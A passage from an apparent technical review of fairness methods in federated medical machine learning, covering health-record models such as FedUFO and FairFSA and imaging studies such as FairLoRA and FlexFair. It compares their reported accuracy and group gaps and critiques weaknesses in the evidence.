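Poulain and colleagues combine two fairness methods. At each site, they train a network to predict death while making it hard for a second network to predict race, an approach also used in Pfohl and colleagues' study of heart disease. Here the second network receives the first one's internal summary of the record but not the outcome, so training pushes the first network to remove everything related to race from that summary, even information that helps predict death. The server then gives more weight to sites with small gaps.

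The gap in the next table is the standard deviation of true positive rates across five racial groups. All four columns include the local step that hides race.

| | Trained alone | FedAvg | FairFed | Poulain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston hospital, uneven split: accuracy (%) | 74.4 | 77.1 | 76.5 | 76.4 |
| Gap | 0.110 | 0.049 | 0.034 | 0.033 |
| Synthetic patients, five dissimilar states: accuracy (%) | 87.7 | 90.1 | 89.4 | 89.7 |
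| Gap | 0.225 | 0.064 | 0.042 | 0.031 |

Changing how the server weights the sites reduced the gap further, but by much less than federated training had. On the Boston data, the improvement over FedAvg was 0.016, about the same as the standard deviation between test runs, and the new weighting rule did no better than FairFed. Adjusting the weights more strongly helped up to a point, after which both fairness and accuracy got worse.

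Federated training produced the largest gain among the dissimilar states. Maine had 39 Black patients and Mississippi had 2,384, so Maine's model could improve a lot by training with the other states. But one program generated all these patient records, so the relation between features and outcome is probably much the same in every state. Real hospitals may also differ in that relation, which would make the gain smaller.

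FedUFO avoids comparing the groups' scores. After each round, the server raises the weight of groups with large prediction errors:

$$\lambda_g \leftarrow \frac{\lambda_g\, e^{\gamma E v_g}}{\sum_h \lambda_h\, e^{\gamma E v_h}}$$

Here $\lambda_g$ is the weight of group $g$, $v_g$ is its average loss, $E$ is the number of local training steps and $\gamma$ sets how fast the weights change. With $\gamma E = 1$, two equally weighted groups with losses of 0.6 and 0.4 would get new weights of 0.55 and 0.45. A further step limits how far the weights can move from equality. Unlike the pairwise penalty, this method's objective does not improve when predictions get worse for the better-off group.

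On the COVID-19 data, FedUFO reduced the racial gap from FedAvg's 0.318 to 0.160, while accuracy fell from 62.3% to 61.5%. The worst-off group's true positive rate rose from 36% to 62%. Poulain and colleagues' method reached a gap of 0.174 in the same test, but its accuracy was only 59.2%. These results come from about 1,400 test patients and have no error bars. Zhang and colleagues' other results on "attribute-level" fairness in this dataset compare patients who died with patients who survived, so they don't measure fairness between demographic groups.

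According to a summary by Mir and colleagues, methods of this kind reduce disparities by 30% to 70% and accuracy by 2% to 8%. FedUFO and the method of Poulain and colleagues each reduced the gaps above by about a third to a half compared with FedAvg. Accuracy fell by less than one point, except with Poulain and colleagues' method on the COVID-19 data, where it fell by about three points.

### A fair model that predicts about 50% for everyone

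Rahman and Purushotham reported the smallest gaps, but probably at the cost of useful predictions. Their method, FairFSA, needs no information about a patient's group. It minimises

$$\sqrt{2\left(\tfrac{1}{\alpha}-1\right)^2+1}\;\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max(0,\, \ell_i - \epsilon)^2} \;+\; \epsilon$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss for patient $i$ and $\alpha$ is the share of patients in the smallest group that the method should protect. Training also chooses the cut-off $\epsilon$ and ignores patients whose loss is below it. The idea is that a badly served group will be among the patients with large losses, whoever they are.

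The table compares FairFSA with FedPseudo, a similar model without the fairness term. The C-index is the counterpart of AUROC for survival times. The Brier score is the squared error of the predicted survival chances, averaged over time, so lower is better. The gap averages three measures of how predictions differ between individuals and groups.

| | C-index | Brier score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
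| Seriously ill adults: FedPseudo | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.077 |
| FairFSA | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| Blood protein study: FedPseudo | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.064 |
| FairFSA | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.001 |
| Cancer registry: FedPseudo | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.036 |
| FairFSA | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.000 |

With FairFSA, the gap almost disappears and the C-index barely changes. But its Brier scores on all three datasets are close to 0.25, the score of a model that gives every patient a 50% chance of survival at all times.

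The formula helps to explain this because each patient's loss is a squared error. A confident prediction that turns out wrong has a loss of nearly 1, while a prediction of 50% has a loss of 0.25 whatever the outcome. Training that concentrates on the largest losses therefore favours predictions near 50%. If everyone's prediction is near 50%, the differences between groups are tiny. The C-index doesn't reveal the problem because, like AUROC, it depends only on how the predictions rank patients.

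FairFSA did well on errors in predicted survival time, so its output has some use. But a doctor who told a patient one of its predicted chances of survival would often be far off. Rahman and Purushotham plan to work on calibration to improve the Brier score.

### Which hospitals lose

Wang and colleagues conclude that personalisation makes models fairer at hospitals with large gaps and less fair at hospitals with small ones. They found a strong positive correlation between each hospital's gap when it trained alone and how much smaller that gap was with Ditto.

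Chance could produce the same pattern. Suppose every hospital has the same true gap, and the measured gaps $g_{\text{alone}}$ and $g_{\text{Ditto}}$ differ only by independent noise of equal size. Then

$$\text{corr}\,(g_{\text{alone}},\; g_{\text{alone}} - g_{\text{Ditto}}) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.71$$

A hospital's gap will usually shrink with the next model if it was large by chance, and grow if it was small by chance. The correlation is higher still if the gaps from local training vary more than those from Ditto. Testing both models on the same patients weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. When Wang and colleagues compared Ditto with FedAvg, whose predictions are more alike, they found no strong correlation.

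Some hospitals may actually be worse off, but this analysis can't identify them. A better analysis would split each hospital's test patients into two halves, use one half to decide whether the hospital's original gap was large, and measure the change in the other half.

Protecting the worst-served hospital can lower accuracy at the others. In an experiment without fairness caps, Cui and colleagues' method reached 60.5% accuracy at the worst-served hospital, compared with about 58% for two other methods designed for the same purpose. Average accuracy fell from 70.0% to 67.4%. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that some hospitals may end up with lower accuracy than they could have reached.

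Zhang and colleagues' results on 1,000 seriously ill adults show the same trade-off in individual patients. With FedAvg, they report accuracies of 68.80% and 54.29% at two simulated sites. These percentages correspond to correct predictions for 86 of 125 patients and 19 of 35, counts that also match the overall accuracy. With FedUFO, the counts are 81 of 125 and 23 of 35, so the larger site lost five correct predictions and the smaller one gained four. The accuracy gap between the sites fell from 14.5 points to 0.9, but it depends on so few patients that a different split could easily change the result.

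Poulain and colleagues' weighting rule has a different cost, because it reduces the influence of the hospital with the largest gap. In every round, each site's weight $\omega_k$ changes as follows, where $F_k$ is its gap:

$$\omega_k \leftarrow \omega_k + \beta\,(F_{\max} - F_k)$$

The server then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. In the earlier FairFed example, hospitals A, B and C had gaps of 0.12, 0.02 and 0.30 and weights of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. With $\beta = 0.5$, this rule would change the weights to 0.56, 0.36 and 0.08. If the gaps stayed the same, hospital C's weight would fall to about 0.01 after ten rounds.

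Hospital C might have a large gap because it has few patients from one group, or because it treats a kind of patient that the others rarely see. In the second case, the shared model would lose the data it most needs. Poulain and colleagues acknowledge that their method could make the model worse for some sites, but they did not examine this. FairFSA's server also gives less weight to sites where the model ranks patients poorly. In a test with three sites, this raised the C-index from 0.67 to 0.69 at the weakest site and lowered it from 0.75 to 0.73 at the strongest.

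### How often studies measure group fairness, and what has reached patients

Of the 38 studies in Mir and colleagues' review, 22 addressed disparities between patient groups, often measuring them by demographic parity and equalised odds. Only four considered combinations of characteristics, such as race and sex together. These shares are probably higher than in federated healthcare research as a whole, because the review included only studies that discussed ethics.

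The newest of the studies with real sites, published by Rahman and colleagues in October 2026, still has no group-fairness term. They compared the model's performance between cities after training but did nothing to equalise it. Federated training raised AUROC to 0.607, from 0.565 when each city trained alone. Cities averaged only about 38 men with HIV each, and Rahman and colleagues describe the results for individual cities as highly uncertain.

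Strong privacy protection would also be hard to add in a network this small. With differential privacy at $\varepsilon = 8$, AUROC fell to 0.553, and at $\varepsilon = 4$ to 0.524, barely better than chance. The model stayed useful only at $\varepsilon$ above 20, which gives no meaningful privacy guarantee.

Few federated models of any kind have reached clinics. Mir and colleagues count five of the 38 studies they reviewed (13%) as real-world deployments. This share is probably too high, because they excluded 74 studies for lacking clinical validation. Rahman and colleagues cite a larger review of 612 healthcare studies, 5.2% of which involved real-life use.

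Researchers tested all the federated models described here that have fairness terms, including FairFML and FedIDA, on past records or synthetic patients. None of these studies used such a model in patient care and measured whether it treated groups more equally. Mir and colleagues' count doesn't show whether any of the five deployed models had a fairness penalty.

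## Medical imaging studies

Hospitals can also use fairness penalties when they train a model on scans or photographs. The closest relative of the pairwise penalty is FlexFair, from 2025. Wei, in *Achieving flexible fairness metrics in federated medical imaging*, describes it as a flexible regularisation term, an addition to the training loss that can serve equal accuracy, demographic parity or equal opportunity (equal true positive rates). All three criteria compare an average between groups:

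$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{|C_1|}\sum_{i \in C_1} z_i \;-\; \frac{1}{|C_2|}\sum_{j \in C_2} z_j$$

For demographic parity, $z$ is the prediction, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are all the patients in each group. For equal opportunity, $C_1$ and $C_2$ are only the patients in each group who have the disease. For equal accuracy, $z$ is 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if not, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are all the patients in each group. The number of patients in $C_1$ and $C_2$ doesn't depend on the model, so hospitals could compute any of these gaps for the whole network from totals, as in FedGFT.

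The pairwise penalties include close counterparts of the first two criteria, but not of equal accuracy. Equal accuracy can hide a serious difference, because a model that misses disease in women and raises false alarms in men may be equally accurate for both. Equal accuracy makes more sense for segmentation, in which a model outlines a structure by labelling every pixel. For that task, demographic parity would require the model to mark equally large areas in both groups, whatever the true size of their tumours.

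Wei reports that FlexFair beat leading methods on both fairness and accuracy in four tasks: outlining polyps, blood vessels in the eye and cervical cancers, and diagnosing skin disease. The cervical cancer images come from 678 patients at four real hospitals, which is rare in this field. That averages about 170 patients per hospital before any are set aside for testing, so a gap measured at one hospital would be very uncertain. The comparison with other methods also doesn't show how much the penalty reduces accuracy, which would require results from the same model with the penalty weight set to zero.

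Three other studies address group fairness in federated imaging. *FairFedMed*, by Li and colleagues (not the *FairFML* team), compares methods on eye images and chest X-rays. *FairMed-FL* (2025) compares federated training with training at each site alone. Alam, Littlefield and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing segmentation fairness through curriculum learning and progressive loss*, trained models to outline hip and knee bones.

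| Study | Images | Sites | Sensitive attribute | Fairness term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei | Polyps, eye vessels, cervical cancer, skin | Four real hospitals for cervical cancer | Demographic groups | Penalty with a choice of three criteria |
| Li and colleagues | Eye images; chest X-rays | Three artificial sites; two real institutions | Race, sex, language, ethnicity, age | None in the loss; some parameters differ by group |
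| *FairMed-FL* | Chest X-rays | Two public datasets, divided by sex and age | Sex, age | None |
| Alam and colleagues | Hip and knee X-rays | Five clinics in one research study | Race and sex | In one method, more weight for sites with similar error rates across groups |

Larger comparisons often leave patient groups out. *FL-MedSegBench* (2026) tests 13 federated methods on eight segmentation datasets, but its fairness measures compare sites.

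### FairFedMed: small gaps with weak models

The eye data come from 16,681 patients at one hospital, Massachusetts Eye and Ear. The task is to detect glaucoma, which 49% of the patients had. The data include a two-dimensional photograph of the back of the eye and a three-dimensional scan for each patient. Li and colleagues divided the patients into three artificial sites of similar size, with slightly different proportions of each group.

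The chest data come from two institutions, with 10,000 X-rays each from the public collections CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. Li and colleagues chose the images so that 40.5% of those from each site showed disease. Matching the disease rates makes the groups easier to compare but removes one of the main ways real hospitals differ.

The FairLoRA study compared its method with five existing ones. FedAvg and FedHEAL train the whole model. PromptFL and FedOTP keep a pretrained image model fixed and learn only its text prompt, while ViTAdapter adds small trainable layers. None of the five is designed to reduce performance gaps between patient groups.

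The next table shows averages for three of them on the eye photographs, with ResNet50 as the image model. The last column is the racial gap in true positive rates, in percentage points.

| | AUROC | Asian patients | Black patients | White patients | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedHEAL | 0.741 | 0.792 | 0.705 | 0.709 | 30.0 |
| PromptFL | 0.708 | 0.692 | 0.677 | 0.711 | 9.1 |
| FedOTP | 0.702 | 0.691 | 0.673 | 0.707 | 10.9 |

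The prompt methods look much fairer, but their AUROC is far lower than FedHEAL's for Asian patients and somewhat lower for Black patients. For White patients, all three methods have about the same AUROC. This is levelling down, although no fairness penalty caused it. Li and colleagues attribute the weaker performance to the fixed image model, which was trained on ordinary pictures rather than medical ones.

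### What FairLoRA changes

FairLoRA starts from the same kind of pretrained model, CLIP, and adjusts its image part. For a patient in group $g$, an adjusted weight matrix is

$$W = W_0 + U S_g V$$

where $W_0$ stays fixed. All groups share $U$ and $V$, which define a small number of possible adjustments (12 in one version of the model and 32 in the other). Each group has its own $S_g$, which sets the strength of each adjustment. The sites train these parts on their own patients, and the server averages them, separately for each group's $S_g$. Nothing in this design penalises a gap, so training can make the model better for every group without making it equally good.

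Here are results by race for the version with 12 adjustments. Both gaps are in percentage points.

| | AUROC | Asian | Black | White | True positive rate gap | Demographic parity difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye photographs, site 2: PromptFL | 0.726 | 0.763 | 0.701 | 0.731 | 15.0 | 4.2 |
| FairLoRA | 0.802 | 0.805 | 0.727 | 0.812 | 19.8 | 18.0 |
| Eye photographs, site 3: PromptFL | 0.747 | 0.725 | 0.732 | 0.750 | 9.7 | 16.4 |
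| FairLoRA | 0.787 | 0.819 | 0.710 | 0.788 | 28.0 | 27.4 |
| Chest X-rays, MIMIC-CXR: PromptFL | 0.787 | 0.784 | 0.709 | 0.817 | 21.1 | 8.4 |
| FairLoRA | 0.842 | 0.839 | 0.823 | 0.856 | 6.4 | 3.6 |

On the chest images, AUROC rose for every group, most of all for Black patients, and both gaps fell by more than half. On the eye photographs, AUROC also rose overall, but both gaps grew at both sites, and AUROC for Black patients fell slightly at site 3. Li and colleagues describe FairLoRA's gaps on the eye photographs as "slightly higher" than those of the prompt methods, which understates the difference between 28.0 and 9.7.

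They prefer a combined measure, the equality-scaled AUC. The published figures fit this formula:

$$\text{ES-AUC} = \frac{\text{AUROC}}{1 + \sum_g |\text{AUROC} - \text{AUROC}_g|}$$

At site 2, the group differences in the ES-AUC denominator add up to 0.067 for PromptFL and 0.088 for FairLoRA, so the disparity is larger with FairLoRA. FairLoRA still has the higher ES-AUC (0.73 against 0.68) because its overall AUROC is higher, so a higher ES-AUC doesn't necessarily mean a smaller gap between groups.

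Much of the improvement may not come from the group-specific numbers. On the eye photographs, adjusting the model in the same way without them raised AUROC by 3 points and ES-AUC by 6 compared with PromptFL. FairLoRA did better still, and it works almost as well when a new patient's group is unknown. When Li and colleagues replaced the patient's race with the population's racial mix, AUROC on the 3D eye scans fell from 0.833 to 0.828, and the gap in true positive rates rose from 17.7 to 18.4 points.

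Some groups are also too small to measure performance reliably. At the third site, three methods have an AUROC of exactly 0.875 for Spanish speakers on the 3D scans, and two have exactly 0.833 on the photographs, with no variation between runs. These values are 7/8 and 5/6, which would fit a test group of about ten people, such as four with glaucoma and six without.

FedAvg's racial gaps at two sites, 23.5 and 19.4 points, are the same for photographs and 3D scans. This may be a copying error and needs checking. The chest comparison leaves out FedAvg, so it doesn't show whether FairLoRA is fairer there than the basic federated method.

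### Federated training compared with training alone

*FairMed-FL* reports that federated training on chest X-rays reduced differences between groups, improved results for the worst-served groups and raised overall performance. It compares the federated models with ones it calls "centralized", but each of those was trained on a single client's data, so the results don't show how federated training compares with pooling all the images.

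The way the sites were formed probably helped. Pandl, Leiser and colleagues studied how to reward hospitals for reducing bias in a shared X-ray model, and found that institutions with data mostly from one group bias the model in that group's favour. A site with mostly men's X-rays is likely to train a model that works better for men, and training jointly with sites that have more women's X-rays should narrow the gap. Hospitals with a balanced mix may gain less.

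Li and colleagues found an effect in the same direction with FairLoRA. Federated training raised AUROC by 1 to 3 points on average compared with training at each site alone, both overall and within racial groups. The result also agrees with Wang and colleagues' findings on intensive care records.

### Hip and knee X-rays: better training for everyone

Alam and colleagues used 761 hip and 707 knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, one per patient. They simulated a network by splitting the dataset by the five clinics that collected it. The racial mix of patients differs widely between clinics. At site A, 157 of the 213 patients with hip X-rays were Black, compared with five of 129 at site B.

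Their main measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the model's outline and the correct one, divided by the area covered by either. They changed local training in two ways:

1. In the "balanced curriculum", training starts with a fifth of the images, balanced by race and sex, and gradually adds the easiest of those left.
2. The "tiered" loss adds $\sum_i \max(w\,\Delta_i, 0)$, where $\Delta_i$ is image $i$'s IoU minus the average, and $w$ falls from a positive to a negative value during training.

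The second change is meant to shift the focus of training from easy images to hard ones. It does this late in training, when the term grows if an image's IoU is below average. Early in training, however, the term as printed grows if an image's IoU is above average, so it would discourage good results on easy images. The term also uses no information about groups.

The table gives results for hips. The gap is the difference between the highest and lowest mean IoU among the four combinations of race and sex.

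| | Mean IoU | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled data, standard training | 0.920 | 0.0067 |
| Pooled data, separate model for each group | 0.659 | 0.0457 |
| Pooled data, curriculum | 0.966 | 0.0004 |
| FedAvg, standard training | 0.898 | 0.0093 |
| FedAvg, curriculum and tiered loss | 0.974 | 0.0004 |
| Sites weighted by IoU, outliers removed, curriculum and tiered loss | 0.976 | 0.0005 |

The gap was below one percentage point even with plain FedAvg, so there was little unfairness to remove. Local training, mostly the curriculum, produced nearly all the improvement. Weighting sites by their IoU added almost nothing on hips, but on knees it raised IoU from 0.948 to 0.973 and cut the gap from 0.0011 to 0.0003.

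This weighting could also harm the group it is meant to help. In each round, the server leaves out any site whose IoU is unusually low. Site A has half of the Black patients with hip X-rays, so a round without it would lose half of the data on them. Alam and colleagues acknowledge they cannot rule out an imbalance between sites.

One of their methods does use a group-fairness measure. It adds privacy noise and gives more weight to sites where the worst-served group's error is close to the best-served group's. Compared with the same noise and ordinary weighting, it widened the gap under standard training, from 0.0051 to 0.0136 on hips and from 0.0053 to 0.0126 on knees. With the curriculum and the tiered loss, it narrowed the gap on both. The results may be erratic because a site such as B has only three Black men and two Black women with hip X-rays, so its fairness score is mostly chance.

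The smallest reported gaps are hard to believe. The hip test set should have about 19 Black men and 43 to 46 patients in each of the other groups. If IoU varied between images with a standard deviation of only 0.01, a fair model would still show an average gap of about 0.0035 by chance, roughly nine times the reported 0.0004. Alam and colleagues tested the significance of differences in overall IoU, not in the gap. Their main federated results for hips contain two identical rows for different methods, as do those for knees, so at least some figures probably need correcting.

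### Where the results conflict

On health records, stronger fairness penalties usually lowered accuracy, but in imaging, Wei, Li and colleagues, and Alam and colleagues all report improving both accuracy and fairness. These findings may be compatible with the health-record results, because the last two studies changed how the model learns instead of penalising a gap. Alam and colleagues' FedAvg model also had so much room to improve that a new training order raised its IoU by more than seven points. Of the three studies, only FlexFair uses a penalty like the pairwise one, so it provides the only direct evidence that such a penalty can avoid the usual loss of accuracy in imaging. Zhou and Goel also narrowed a gap on chest X-rays without losing accuracy, but they corrected the model after training.

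The studies' results on tailoring a model to each group also seem to conflict. Separate hip models for each combination of race and sex did very badly, while FairLoRA's group-specific adjustments were associated with higher AUROC. The results probably differ because FairLoRA shares more across groups. It learns nearly everything from all patients and keeps only a few numbers specific to each group, whereas the separate hip model for Black men had only about 66 X-rays to learn from.

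### When the gap comes from the scanner

An image depends on the machine and settings as well as the patient. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* (2023) describes models for COVID-19 and pneumonia that learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from instead of the disease. If hospitals serve different groups, such a model can produce a racial gap without responding to race.

Images can also reveal a patient's group. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022) found that models could identify race from chest X-rays, with AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.99 among patients of similar body-mass index. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of only 0.55. Leaving race out of the inputs therefore doesn't prevent an image model from using it, though it might for a model with only a few clinical features. A model trained with a fairness penalty could in principle detect a patient's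 group and raise or lower the score to match, which would amount to a separate threshold for each group.

Differences in equipment can create a gap in accuracy between groups within one hospital, just as differences between hospitals can across a network. If a model misses more disease on portable X-rays than on fixed ones, and women are more likely than men to have portable X-rays, it will miss more disease in women even if it is equally accurate for both sexes on each type of machine. A fairness penalty could close this gap by favouring women on both types, but the model would still be less accurate on portable X-rays.

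*A4-MR* (2026) compared MRI results by sex, age, race, magnet strength and scanner manufacturer, and found consistent disparities only by manufacturer. The amount of data didn't explain this, because a classifier trained on scans from several manufacturers did as well as one trained on the same number of Siemens scans. *Geographic and demographic gaps in publicly available Alzheimer's disease datasets* warns that a model trained mainly on Siemens scans from Germany and the United States may fail on other manufacturers' scans from Brazil or India.

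Scan timing can mislead in the same way. In *Intersectional Disentangling of Temporal and Acquisition Bias in Fetal Ultrasound* (2026), the groups with the largest errors had extreme pixel spacing and extreme intervals between scan and delivery. Even a standard formula based on body measurements had larger errors at longer intervals, so the difficulty of the task caused much of the error.

The federated studies differ in how far differences between sites could explain their group gaps. Li and colleagues' eye images all come from one hospital and one make of device, so scanner make can't explain the racial gaps there. Their two chest collections differ in imaging protocols as well as in patients' race, age and sex, and any of these could cause a network-wide gap between those sites. Alam and colleagues note that their clinics belonged to one coordinated study, which doesn't capture the full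 range of scanners and working practices at independent hospitals.

A network can separate these causes by comparing groups among patients with the same hospital, scanner and type of view. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) compares groups within the same hospital, X-ray view and age band. It also cites earlier work in which choosing a separate threshold for each view reduced a racial difference in missed disease. If a gap disappears in such a comparison, the network should improve the model's performance on the weaker equipment before adding a fairness penalty.

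With two groups, two outcomes and three types of scanner, this check would require each hospital to report 12 cells instead of four. Many cells would contain only a few patients, which would make the gaps between groups less certain and the totals harder to keep private.
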